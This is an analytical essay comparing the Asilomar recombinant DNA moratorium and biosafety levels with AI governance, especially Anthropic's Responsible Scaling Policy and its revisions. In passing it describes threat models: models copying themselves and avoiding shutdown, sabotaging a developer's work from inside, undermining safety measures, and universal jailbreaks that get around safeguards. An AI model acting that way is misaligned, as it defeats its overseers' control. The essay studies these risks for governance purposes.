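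A second conclusion is that a pause can work. The moratorium is strong evidence that scientists can stop promising research on request, at least for a while. But conditions were favorable, because the committee named particular experiments, a conference was coming at which people could argue for lifting the ban, and the field was small. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would by then be far harder to reach, because the community was larger and competition more intense. The delay also outlasted the moratorium. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against it, and complained that he had to wait a couple of years and think about regulations when there was science to do.

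Watson came to represent a third view, that the fears were exaggerated. Berg and Singer reported that millions of experiments had been done by 1995 with no documented hazard to public health. Biologists have also learned that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the hybrids were less novel than they had seemed. Berg conceded that the scientists overestimated the risks but maintained that caution was sensible when they had no data. Grace also defends them, noting that most of the committee thought the experiments were probably harmless and arguing that it is consistent to believe a disaster is unlikely and still prepare for it.

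The good record doesn't show that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The geneticist George Church told Grace about later experiments in which the supposedly helpless *E. coli* survived by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers and intestines. The record also covers only accidents. Baltimore had ruled out discussing weapons on the first day, but after the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that weapons scientists there had used recombinant DNA techniques. Church thinks the participants should have been worrying about deliberate misuse.

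The harshest reading of Asilomar is that experts kept the public and the legislature out. Singer wrote in a 1976 letter that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation." The organizers refused to publish one working group's full report because it might look like a dissent, and Baltimore had warned that scientists who failed to agree would lose control of the issue. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) draws on several scholars who make this case. Hurlbut, for one, has argued that a democracy should shape technologies around a shared idea of the public good rather than leave this to the people who stand to profit. On this view, the narrow agenda did the most damage, because by the time others joined the discussion, the only question left was how to do the research safely.

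Berg and Baltimore thought the meeting succeeded because its agenda was narrow. They contrasted it with later conferences on embryonic stem cells, where people who disagreed about when life begins failed to engage with one another's arguments. Berg also stressed that journalists took part fully, on the condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. These conditions explain how the scientists reached agreement, but they don't answer the complaint that the scientists were settling a matter that affected everyone else. Cambridge did include non-scientists in the decision, and research there resumed under their review board.

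Several of the original organizers returned to Asilomar in 2000 to meet with a more mixed group that included philosophers, lawyers and officials. Blue and Hogan report that participants no longer considered the 1975 model appropriate, because opinion about biotechnology had polarized and commercial interests had given scientists conflicts of interest.

### Grace's comparison with AI

Grace wrote the 2015 report to find out whether early work on AI safety was as hopeless as it might seem. Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had helped identify six features that made such work unpromising. The danger was unlike earlier ones, few eminent scientists were worried, and the predictions were complicated. The remedies would be useless if the danger never came, there would be little feedback along the way, and people were acting at least fifteen years ahead of the danger. If Asilomar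 had these features and still succeeded, early work on AI safety might also succeed.

Grace found that Asilomar had most of them, at least in part. The risk was fairly new and hard to reason about, and nobody could safely learn by trial and error. Most of the precautions were specific to recombinant DNA, although better laboratory habits were useful in any case. Grace found two clear differences. Many leading biologists were worried in 1975, whereas AI researchers seldom led the efforts on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could do the following week, not with something fifteen years off. MIRI published the report with a note that nobody had separately vetted its conclusions.

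Both differences had shrunk by 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers, and people were asking for limits on systems that companies were about to train. The comparison still supports only a modest conclusion, that specialists can sometimes act in time on a danger nobody has yet seen. It gives no reason to prefer one AI rule to another, and Grace doubted that even the biologists would have accepted a long halt if the evidence of danger had stayed weak.

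### The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 by academics and technology entrepreneurs, held an invitation-only conference on "beneficial AI" at Asilomar in January 2017. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports that FLI chose the site deliberately. Leading AI researchers and company founders attended, along with economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers. Their sessions covered automation and jobs, the obstacles to human-level AI, how to prepare for superintelligence, and how to update the law.

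The conference produced 23 principles under three headings: research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The first is that AI research should aim at beneficial, not undirected, intelligence. Others are that researchers and policy-makers should cooperate, people should have control over the data they generate, and AI should benefit as many people as possible. Another is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and should be planned for with corresponding care. Thousands of people and organizations have signed the principles.

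The 2017 AI principles were voluntary and unenforceable. No funder made them a condition of its money, and no committee checked whether signers followed them. They were also too general for anyone to check, because they did not specify which training runs needed which precautions or which should be postponed. The 1975 statement, by contrast, specified that a certain experiment required gloves and a safety cabinet and that another was off limits above 10 liters. In 2023, Quartz similarly argued that AI still needed an industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them.

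The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles are closer to the letter that biologists sent to the National Academy of Sciences in 1973 than to the 1975 conference. Both the letter and the principles announced a shared concern before anybody had worked out what to do about it. The name "Asilomar" suggests the later stage, when scientists had settled the details and a funder was ready to enforce them. Any trust the AI principles gained from the name was borrowed from the 1975 conference, though nobody seems to have measured whether they gained any.

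### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that they and outside experts could develop shared safety protocols. The letter quoted the 2017 principle about planning and care, and the signers complained that no such planning was happening. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first signers, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed.

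The leading companies did not pause. The letter had more effect on the public conversation, which Max Tegmark, FLI's president, later said was part of its aim. Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed that statement, which did not ask companies to do anything specific. The White House also called in executives from Google and Microsoft that spring to discuss safeguards, although it might well have done so without the letter.

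Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, rejected the letter for other reasons. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for harm that was already happening.

Anyone who cites 1974 as evidence that the 2023 pause could have worked has to account for large differences between the two requests. Berg's committee asked researchers to postpone a short list of experiments, and a molecular biologist could tell at once whether a planned experiment was on it. FLI asked labs to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4," when OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4. Neither a rival lab nor an outsider could have told whether the lab's next model crossed that line.

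The biologists also had reason to expect that restraint would be worthwhile. Most of them expected the upcoming conference to let them resume, and a laboratory that held back lost little if the others did too. For an AI company, six months was long enough for a competitor to take its customers, and no meeting was scheduled to decide when and how the pause would end. A pause might have been feasible with an inspector to check compliance, but the 1974 proposal had succeeded without one.

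### Did the AI version copy the original's exclusions?

Blue and Hogan think FLI repeated the worst parts of the 1975 model. The organizers again chose who could come and what they would discuss, and the public received the finished result. Blue and Hogan list well-known critics of the industry who were absent, including Gebru, Bender, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. They also argue that FLI used the meeting to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority, at the expense of people whom AI systems already harm. They add that the process strengthened AI companies' hold over AI policy, since many participants had money in AI, unlike the publicly funded biologists of 1975.

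The criticism about participation is hard to dispute. FLI published the talks and the principles, but publishing the principles did not give people a say in making them.

FLI's defenders have a good reply on subject matter. The 1975 organizers kept weapons and the ethics of human genetic engineering off the agenda to concentrate on laboratory safety. The 2017 conference had sessions on law, ethics and the economy, and some of its principles deal with privacy and the sharing of benefits. It may have handled these subjects badly, as Blue and Hogan believe, but it did not rule them out. Blue and Hogan also contrast the biologists' focus on risks they understood with FLI's speculation about unknown ones, but many of the biologists called their own fears speculative, and the 1975 statement gives ignorance as the reason for caution.

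A defender could add that the 2023 letter asked governments to step in. That weakens the charge that FLI wanted companies to regulate themselves. The signers invited legislation, unlike Singer and other biologists, who had lobbied against it. Still, the letter left the protocols to laboratories and experts, and spoke of giving society "a chance to adapt," which Blue and Hogan reasonably read as a passive role for everybody else.

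The charge about longtermism concerns the motives behind the proposals more than their merit. If planning for advanced AI is a good idea, it is still a good idea when longtermists propose it. Their motives matter more when asking which topics worth discussing were left off the list.

### Berg's warning about companies

People who argue for self-regulation in AI usually say that biologists wrote and followed their own rules, so AI developers can too. Berg gave a reason to doubt this in a 2008 essay for *Nature*. Berg wrote that most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s belonged to public institutions and could therefore meet and speak freely. The essay advised publicly funded scientists to join with the public early in deciding how to regulate a new technology, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late." Berg was writing about science in general.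 Quartz applied the contrast to AI, where most researchers work for companies and a few of those companies lead.

The four-question test exposes a weakness in the argument, which relies on researchers having restrained themselves without a law. In biosafety, this was fully true during the moratorium but only partly true afterwards, when NIH controlled most of the funding. Frontier AI developers have no such common funder, and the 2017 principles did not provide a substitute.

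The history of the biotechnology industry complicates Berg's warning. Berg told Grace that companies obeyed the guidelines better than almost any university. They could afford the best facilities, and their plants stood in ordinary neighborhoods, where Berg guessed that protesters would have shut them down for breaking the rules. This suggests that private companies will follow voluntary rules when the cost is low and neighbors are watching.

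The guidelines were also easier for companies to follow because they were behind the universities. For the first five or ten years, Berg recalled, most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technique, and his department at Stanford ran a program to teach them. The companies had to spend some money on construction to follow the guidelines, but they had no lead over their rivals to lose. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are ahead of the universities and could lose that lead if they were delayed.

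The academics of the 1970s were also closer to business than Berg's contrast implies. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), a historical article, describes tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes around one of the early gene-splicing experiments, before the 1975 meeting. Cohen and Boyer's work led to the patent that helped launch the industry. So commercial motives did not by themselves prevent restraint. The more important difference for AI is that the biologists shared a funder, while the companies do not. A government could gain similar leverage over AI developers, for example by making safety rules a condition of public contracts, but the developers would then be following the government's rules as well as their own.

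### The 2025 anniversary meeting

About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. The organizers, who included the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy, deliberately invited many early-career scientists.

Some of the discussion bore indirectly on whether AI companies should copy the rules of 1975. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) describes scientists trying to prepare for technologies that barely exist. Kate Adamala had recently joined a call for a moratorium on "mirror life," organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which might evade immune systems. Other researchers want to release engineered microbes, for example to repair cracks in concrete, and the containment levels of 1975 offer little help with organisms meant to live outdoors. AI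 developers have a similar difficulty with any rule modelled on containment, because they train most of their models for release to customers.

The meeting drew some of the same criticism as its predecessor. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, questioned its funding from the drug company Amgen and from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy with an interest in the bioeconomy. The organizers said funders had no direct influence on the event's design or aims.

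Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, doubted that anyone could repeat what happened in 1975, when so few people could do the work that they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread. Imperiale also no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide. His first doubt applies less to frontier AI than to modern biology, because so few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Their leaders could easily meet in one room, but they would be competitors who answer to investors, and there would be no equivalent of the NIH to enforce an agreement.

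## What AI Safety Levels took from biosafety levels

The 1975 conference left behind a system of graded containment levels as well as the memory of a moratorium. A company can adopt such a system without its rivals' agreement. In September 2023, six months after the call for a pause, Anthropic published a policy based on numbered safety levels for AI. Two researchers had suggested something similar four years earlier.

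### A list of practices from 2019

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, asked how machine-learning researchers should release work that could help people fake voices, faces and text. They looked at how other fields handle dangerous research and picked out seven parts of biosafety: written procedures, a safety officer in the laboratory, training, buildings designed for safety, outside audits, safety levels, and organizations that define the levels, such as the CDC.

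They listed the levels separately from those who define them, which made it clear that a field could copy one without the other. They thought machine learning might benefit from both. They also suggested that a person or organization that passed an audit could get access to all the research material at a given safety level. This is closer to registration with the select-agent program than to a biosafety level, because it clears the user instead of grading the laboratory.

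Ovadya and Whittlestone laid out options without arguing for any particular rule. They warned that a practice found in another field may be neither common nor effective there, and they left that question to others. The warning applies to their own item on audits, which they described as usually random visits by local government. In the United States, a federal program conducts the unannounced inspections, and it covers only listed organisms. They also foresaw a problem for any set of levels in AI, the "slow drip," in which research advances so gradually that nobody can tell where it becomes dangerous.

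### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through either more computing power or better methods. The policy centered on a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

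- ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no such risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.
- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about bioweapons that was too unreliable to be useful. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here, and thought its competitors' models probably belonged here too.
- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own.
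- ASL-4 was a guess. It might include a model that had become the main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks, one that could keep copying itself and avoiding shutdown in the real world, or one that would greatly speed up a malicious AI program.

Each level came with two kinds of safeguards. Deployment measures governed the use of a model, including use by Anthropic's own staff. Containment measures applied even if nobody used it. Laboratory containment stops microbes from escaping, whereas containment at ASL-3 mostly meant preventing theft of the model. This was because Anthropic thought a model at that level was unlikely to escape by itself but could be disastrous if someone stole and misused it.

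At ASL-3, Anthropic promised to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal them and a government could steal them only at significant expense. Before release, leading experts would try to get the model to help with a catastrophic attack, probably spending dozens of hours on each subject. Anthropic could release the model only if the experts failed, which is a much stronger commitment than promising to run the test.

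A model could reach ASL-3 through either its potential for misuse or its autonomy. Anthropic had not yet settled on a way to measure misuse risk and was working on one with biosecurity experts. For autonomy, it offered five sample tasks that would each take a human specialist about two to eight hours. One was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's own service that would collect customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

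If a model crossed a threshold before the matching containment measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. Training could resume once the measures were in place, or once Anthropic had replaced the test because an investigation found it too sensitive. If the model was already well past the threshold, staff would lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

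Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. But in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments.

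### The two systems side by side

The biosafety column below draws on CDC's manual, the NIH rules and the select-agent regulations. The other column describes Anthropic's policy as first published.

| | US biosafety | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the hazard | CDC and NIH define the levels and recommend one for many organisms; researchers and institutional committees assess particular experiments | Anthropic, with advice from outside experts |
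| Whether hazards are known in advance | Mostly, though someone must assess new or altered organisms | For ASL-1 and ASL-2; nobody had yet built a model for the higher levels |
| Whether the top level is fixed | Yes, at BSL-4 | No; ASL-4 was undefined, and Anthropic expected levels beyond it |
| Who checks compliance | The institution's committee and safety officer; federal inspectors if the laboratory holds listed organisms | An Anthropic employee who reports to the board and to a trust whose members have no financial stake; outside reviewers for computer security; possibly wider outside audits at ASL-4 |
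| Who can stop work | The committee; NIH, through its approvals and funding; the select-agent program, for listed organisms | Anthropic |
| What happens after a breach | The institution reports serious accidents and reviews them; NIH can cut funding; the select-agent program can suspend a registration or refer a case for penalties | Anthropic locks down a model that has passed its level, investigates, and revises the policy; staff report failures to the board; no outside penalty |

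Anthropic itself pointed out the differences in the second and third rows. It wrote that the highest biosafety levels include pathogens that exist today, while its own higher levels were for systems nobody had built. It compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it." The last three rows are the basis for a later criticism that the biosafety name suggested stronger oversight than the policy contained.

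Insiders make many of the judgments in biosafety too. An early text of the federal manual, included in the National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989), makes the laboratory director "directly and primarily responsible" for safe operation. But a committee or a federal agency can refuse permission for much of the riskier work.

The systems also change at different speeds. Anthropic's announcement accurately contrasted the "relatively stable" biosafety levels with a policy that would need rapid revision. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, compares the 2009 and 2020 editions of the federal manual. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

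Another difference is that biologists rate organisms and laboratory precautions on separate scales. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that "ASL-3" mainly meant a set of precautions, as "BSL-3" does, but that it was convenient to call a model ASL-3 as well. Using one label for both meant that a model dangerous in a single respect would need all the ASL-3 precautions. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped applying the label to models so that it could match safeguards to particular abilities.

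### Deciding on precautions in advance

Both principles of the 1975 Asilomar statement, that containment should be planned from the start and that it should match the risk, also appear in Anthropic's policy. The policy required the company to have ASL-3 security in place and to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, explain why Anthropic gave each safety level an if-then structure. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI's general progress was predictable but that nobody could predict when a model would acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which each new car might unexpectedly be able to fire a rocket boost. Under each safety level, if a model showed a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic would not release it or train a more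 powerful one until certain safeguards were ready.

There are two good reasons to write such a rule early. First, a company that has just spent a lot of money on a model will be tempted to decide that the model is safe, and a threshold written beforehand makes it harder to do so quietly. Second, some precautions take a long time to prepare. A laboratory can't install an airlock on the day a virus arrives, and Amodei said that Anthropic's security and testing teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

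There is some evidence that this worked. Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that the need to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company was assessing its own policy, and it might have built the filters anyway, but a deadline tied to the next product plausibly led it to build them sooner.

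Matching precautions to risk also kept requirements light at the lower levels. ASL-1 required nothing. Strict security for a chess program, for example, would have been expensive and made nobody safer. ASL-2 overlapped heavily with commitments that Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House that July, and Anthropic assured customers that its existing products would not change.

A level could also go down. Anthropic measured danger against what people could already do without advanced AI, so a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if the world's defenses improved. Biologists similarly consider whether a vaccine exists. But Anthropic would also allow a lower level if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a 2023 review, proposed a fixed baseline instead, such as what search engines offered in 2021. In the discussion that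 followed, Vaniver worried that companies would benefit when information they wanted their models to provide spread elsewhere. Vaniver also noted that searching for pipe bomb instructions may draw police attention, so the same instructions from a chatbot could be more dangerous. Anthropic had partly closed the loophole created by a moving baseline by excluding other companies' language models from it.

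On the four-question test, the comparison gives a reason to have AI safety levels, but not to let a company set its own. Biosafety fixes precautions in advance and grades them by risk. AI developers can do the same, and Anthropic's policy did so for at least its first three levels.

The argument for the policy doesn't depend on biosafety, though. The comparison mainly helped people understand the design. The general idea of an RSP came from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. The group's published explanation of the idea never mentions biosafety levels. Amodei devised the ASL system for Anthropic, and the company's announcement also compared the policy to testing cars and aircraft before they go on sale.

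### Between "stop now" and "wait and see"

The policy appeared while people were still arguing over the six-month pause. Some wanted to stop training more powerful models immediately, while others thought it was too early to worry and that researchers would learn about the dangers only by building better systems. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed an approach meant to appeal to both groups. Developers would continue unless dangerous abilities appeared, in which case they would stop until their protections were strong enough.

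Biosafety makes this compromise easy to understand. Few people would close every microbiology laboratory because Ebola exists, or wait for an outbreak before building a sealed room to study it in. People who disagree about the future of AI can support the same rule, because those who think AI is very dangerous expect the thresholds to be crossed soon and the pauses to be long, while those who think the fears are exaggerated expect the thresholds to impose little burden.

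The proposal also avoided two weaknesses of the 2023 open letter, which fixed the pause's start and minimum length regardless of what anyone learned in the meantime. As Vaniver explained, a company with an RSP decides when to pause based on its model's abilities and when to resume based on the state of its security. The pause could last much longer than the letter's six-month minimum. METR suggested that a policy might require an indefinite pause if AI became capable of causing human extinction, because adequate protection might need major scientific advances.

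People who wanted to stop AI development and people who wanted to continue it both had to trust the tests. METR made its case on the condition that "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" and admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Missed dangers would defeat the purpose for the first group, and false alarms would annoy the second. A microbiologist can usually identify a bacterium well enough to look up its recommended biosafety level, but in 2023 AI developers had no comparably reliable way to identify a dangerous model.

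People who wanted an immediate halt had another reason not to support responsible scaling policies (RSPs). METR suggested that a developer could reserve the right to continue if its competitors' recklessness posed a greater risk, provided it had exhausted the alternatives and openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. That exception would apply in the kind of race that worried them most. Vaniver thought RSPs were much better than scaling without one, but was not convinced that "scale until our tests tell us to stop" was much better than stopping now.

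Some readers also feared that METR was presenting RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for a global pause if one could be achieved. In October 2023 METR revised its page to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs to replace regulation. Amodei made a similar point at the summit, describing RSPs as a prototype for regulation.

### Known pathogens and speculative tiers

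Vaniver's review praised the promise to budget for a pause and the appointment of one person responsible for the policy. It also identified the comparison's weakest point, which is that the people who designed biosafety levels could assign specific pathogens to each tier, while the AI tiers "must necessarily be speculative."

Pathogens had a long record of infecting laboratory workers. The early manual text in the National Research Council's book describes surveys that had counted 3,921 laboratory infections by 1976, with brucellosis, typhoid and tuberculosis among the most common. A scientist who recommended strict precautions for one of these diseases could point to people who had caught it at work, but Anthropic had no comparable record of catastrophes to cite for ASL-3.

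Biosafety has had speculative tiers too. In 1975 nobody had a list of harmful hybrids to assign to the Asilomar levels, and NIH later relaxed the resulting rules as evidence came in. So a tier can be useful before anyone knows what belongs in it, as long as somebody revises it.

A list of known hazards can be used to show that precautions work and to choose the right ones before work begins. AI developers have no such list. For the release of a model, Anthropic had a reasonable substitute for the first use, because it could train the model, add the safeguards, and have experts attack it before any customer had access. The second use is harder to replace. A technician who orders a vial of *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* knows which hazard to prepare for before it arrives, whereas an AI developer finds out what a model can do by building it, and by then the model can already be stolen.

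Anthropic tried to solve this with a safety buffer. It planned to test models each time "effective compute," a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It also aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, for example, the test would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but the same model would at the next test, at 396 units, which is still well below 600.

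The arithmetic works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly and the tests detect them. Vaniver doubted both, because an ability might appear suddenly and a test cannot prove that a model lacks one. A commenter replied that this was an engineering problem that developers could reduce by making the tests more sensitive. Anthropic's later experience supports Vaniver's doubts about the arithmetic. In 2024 the company removed the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

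Vaniver also asked how a company should treat an untested model. Anthropic would handle it as ASL-2 until a test triggered a higher level. Vaniver preferred that the first ASL-3 model appear in a laboratory that already had ASL-3 security, since news of a sudden pause could leak and alert thieves to something worth stealing. If Anthropic's researchers saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase would produce an ASL-3 model, Vaniver wrote, it was not obvious whether they would go ahead or whether they should.

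Biosafety offers precedents for both choices. Vaniver noted that samples from space count as BSL-4 by default. But hospital laboratories normally begin work on a patient's sample at BSL-2 without knowing what is in it, unless they suspect something like a hemorrhagic fever. This is sensible because most samples are harmless enough, but these laboratories account for many of the exposures that the select-agent program recorded in 2024. Anthropic's choice resembled the hospitals'. It was easier to defend in 2023, when Anthropic believed current models were well below ASL-3, than it would be for a model expected to come close to ASL-3.

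The lack of known examples is therefore a small problem for ASL-2, which covered existing models, and a moderate one for ASL-3, where good computer security would help whatever the model could do. It is the biggest problem for ASL-4, which Anthropic thought might require proof that a model would not try to undermine its developers' safety measures. Nobody knew how to provide that proof. Vaniver feared that a smooth move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 would give people false confidence about the move to ASL-4. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, even at the thresholds it had defined in detail.

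Vaniver still considered the policy "a move towards adequacy" and liked that Anthropic presented it as unfinished. One commenter who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories thought biosafety was a good metaphor but objected that the commitments were voluntary.

### What other developers called their levels

Anthropic hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so over the following months, though neither used the biosafety name. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in a trial version in December 2023, rated several kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 used "critical capability levels," the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection.

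OpenAI's ratings described how dangerous a model was, so they were more like risk groups than biosafety levels. Google DeepMind had dropped the biological language, but its separate scales for a model's abilities and for the security around it were closer to biosafety than Anthropic's single label was. However, a scale of precautions only protects people once it is clear which dangers require which precautions. In the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, one commenter complained that Google DeepMind had listed capability levels and security levels without committing to particular security for a particular capability. The same commenter thought OpenAI's security requirements were inadequate, and noted that xAI, Meta and DeepSeek had not yet published any safety policy.

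The if-then structure spread further than the biosafety name. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic now relies less on the levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses "ASL" for the protections on its existing models, but for future models it calls for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is under control, because Anthropic found fixed lists of precautions too rigid.

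## How AI Safety Levels were revised between 2024 and 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every revision to the policy. Readers can use it to check which ideas from biosafety remained useful once the company had to apply them to real models. Anthropic wrote the log, so it contains only the reasons the company chose to give.

### October 2024: new labels and no fixed tests

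Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on October 15, 2024. Anthropic restricted the "ASL" label to safeguards, which brought the system closer to biosafety, which has separate scales for pathogens and containment.

The bigger departure from biosafety was in testing. Anthropic had hoped to recognize a dangerous model much as a microbiologist recognizes a known organism, using tests that it wrote in advance and its board approved. It dropped this plan because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic took this approach partly from safety cases, the structured arguments that operators of hazardous systems write to show that they are safe enough to run. Its announcement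 mentioned risk management in "other high-consequence industries."

Version 2.0 also relaxed the rule on autonomy. A model that did well on the autonomy tasks would no longer need ASL-3 precautions, only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that those abilities were not dangerous enough to require them. NIH similarly relaxed its recombinant DNA rules, though it had evidence from several years of harmless experiments.

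In the same month Anthropic admitted to four lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, though the rules could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one subject were not designed to establish the promised safety buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal, which is plausible. It then rewrote the rules behind three of them. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, whereas a university that reported a laboratory accident late could not extend its own deadline.

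### March 2025: thresholds without a ladder

Version 2.1, of March 31, 2025, dropped the assumption that dangers can be ranked on a single scale. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

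Anthropic had previously promised to define the tests for each level before it built a model at the level below. It dropped that promise because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels," and instead promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

A single ladder of safety levels suits laboratories because most of their precautions serve the same purpose, keeping microbes away from people. Dangerous abilities in AI can call for different kinds of precaution. If a model can help amateurs make a weapon, its developer needs to control what users can get out of it. If a model can do AI research, the developer also needs to watch what it does inside the company. A model might have either ability without the other.

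The change was also convenient for Anthropic, which activated ASL-3 within about two months and, under the old promise, should have defined the tests for ASL-4 by then. The company had done part of that work, since Version 2.1 described some abilities that would need more than ASL-3.

### May 2025: insiders and the start of ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025, and changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could meet the standard even if a skilled employee could steal a model.

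Biosafety rules also guard against people with authorized access, which is why the FBI checks anyone who will handle a listed organism. Anthropic gave two reasons for treating insiders differently. For biological risks, it feared that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. For automated AI research, it mainly feared that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

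The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one employee who stole a model could publish it for everyone. Anthropic would reply that few employees could steal one, so they add little to the total risk. That may be right, but the company narrowed the standard in the same month it had to start meeting it.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for its relevant models that month. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not found that the models were dangerous. Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3.0. He was defending a change he had wanted for a year, though he also described several things that reflect badly on the old policy and his own part in it.

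### What ASL-3 achieved

Karnofsky's best example of success is resistance to jailbreaks on a few subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of resistance without something very similar to the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that filter out dangerous requests largely because of the policy.

The harder part was getting the whole company to use the filters. Engineers had to fit them into live products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partner companies selling access to the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal with an executive responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate. That cooperation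 was probably the most useful result of the levels, and biosafety officers do similar work to secure it in universities.

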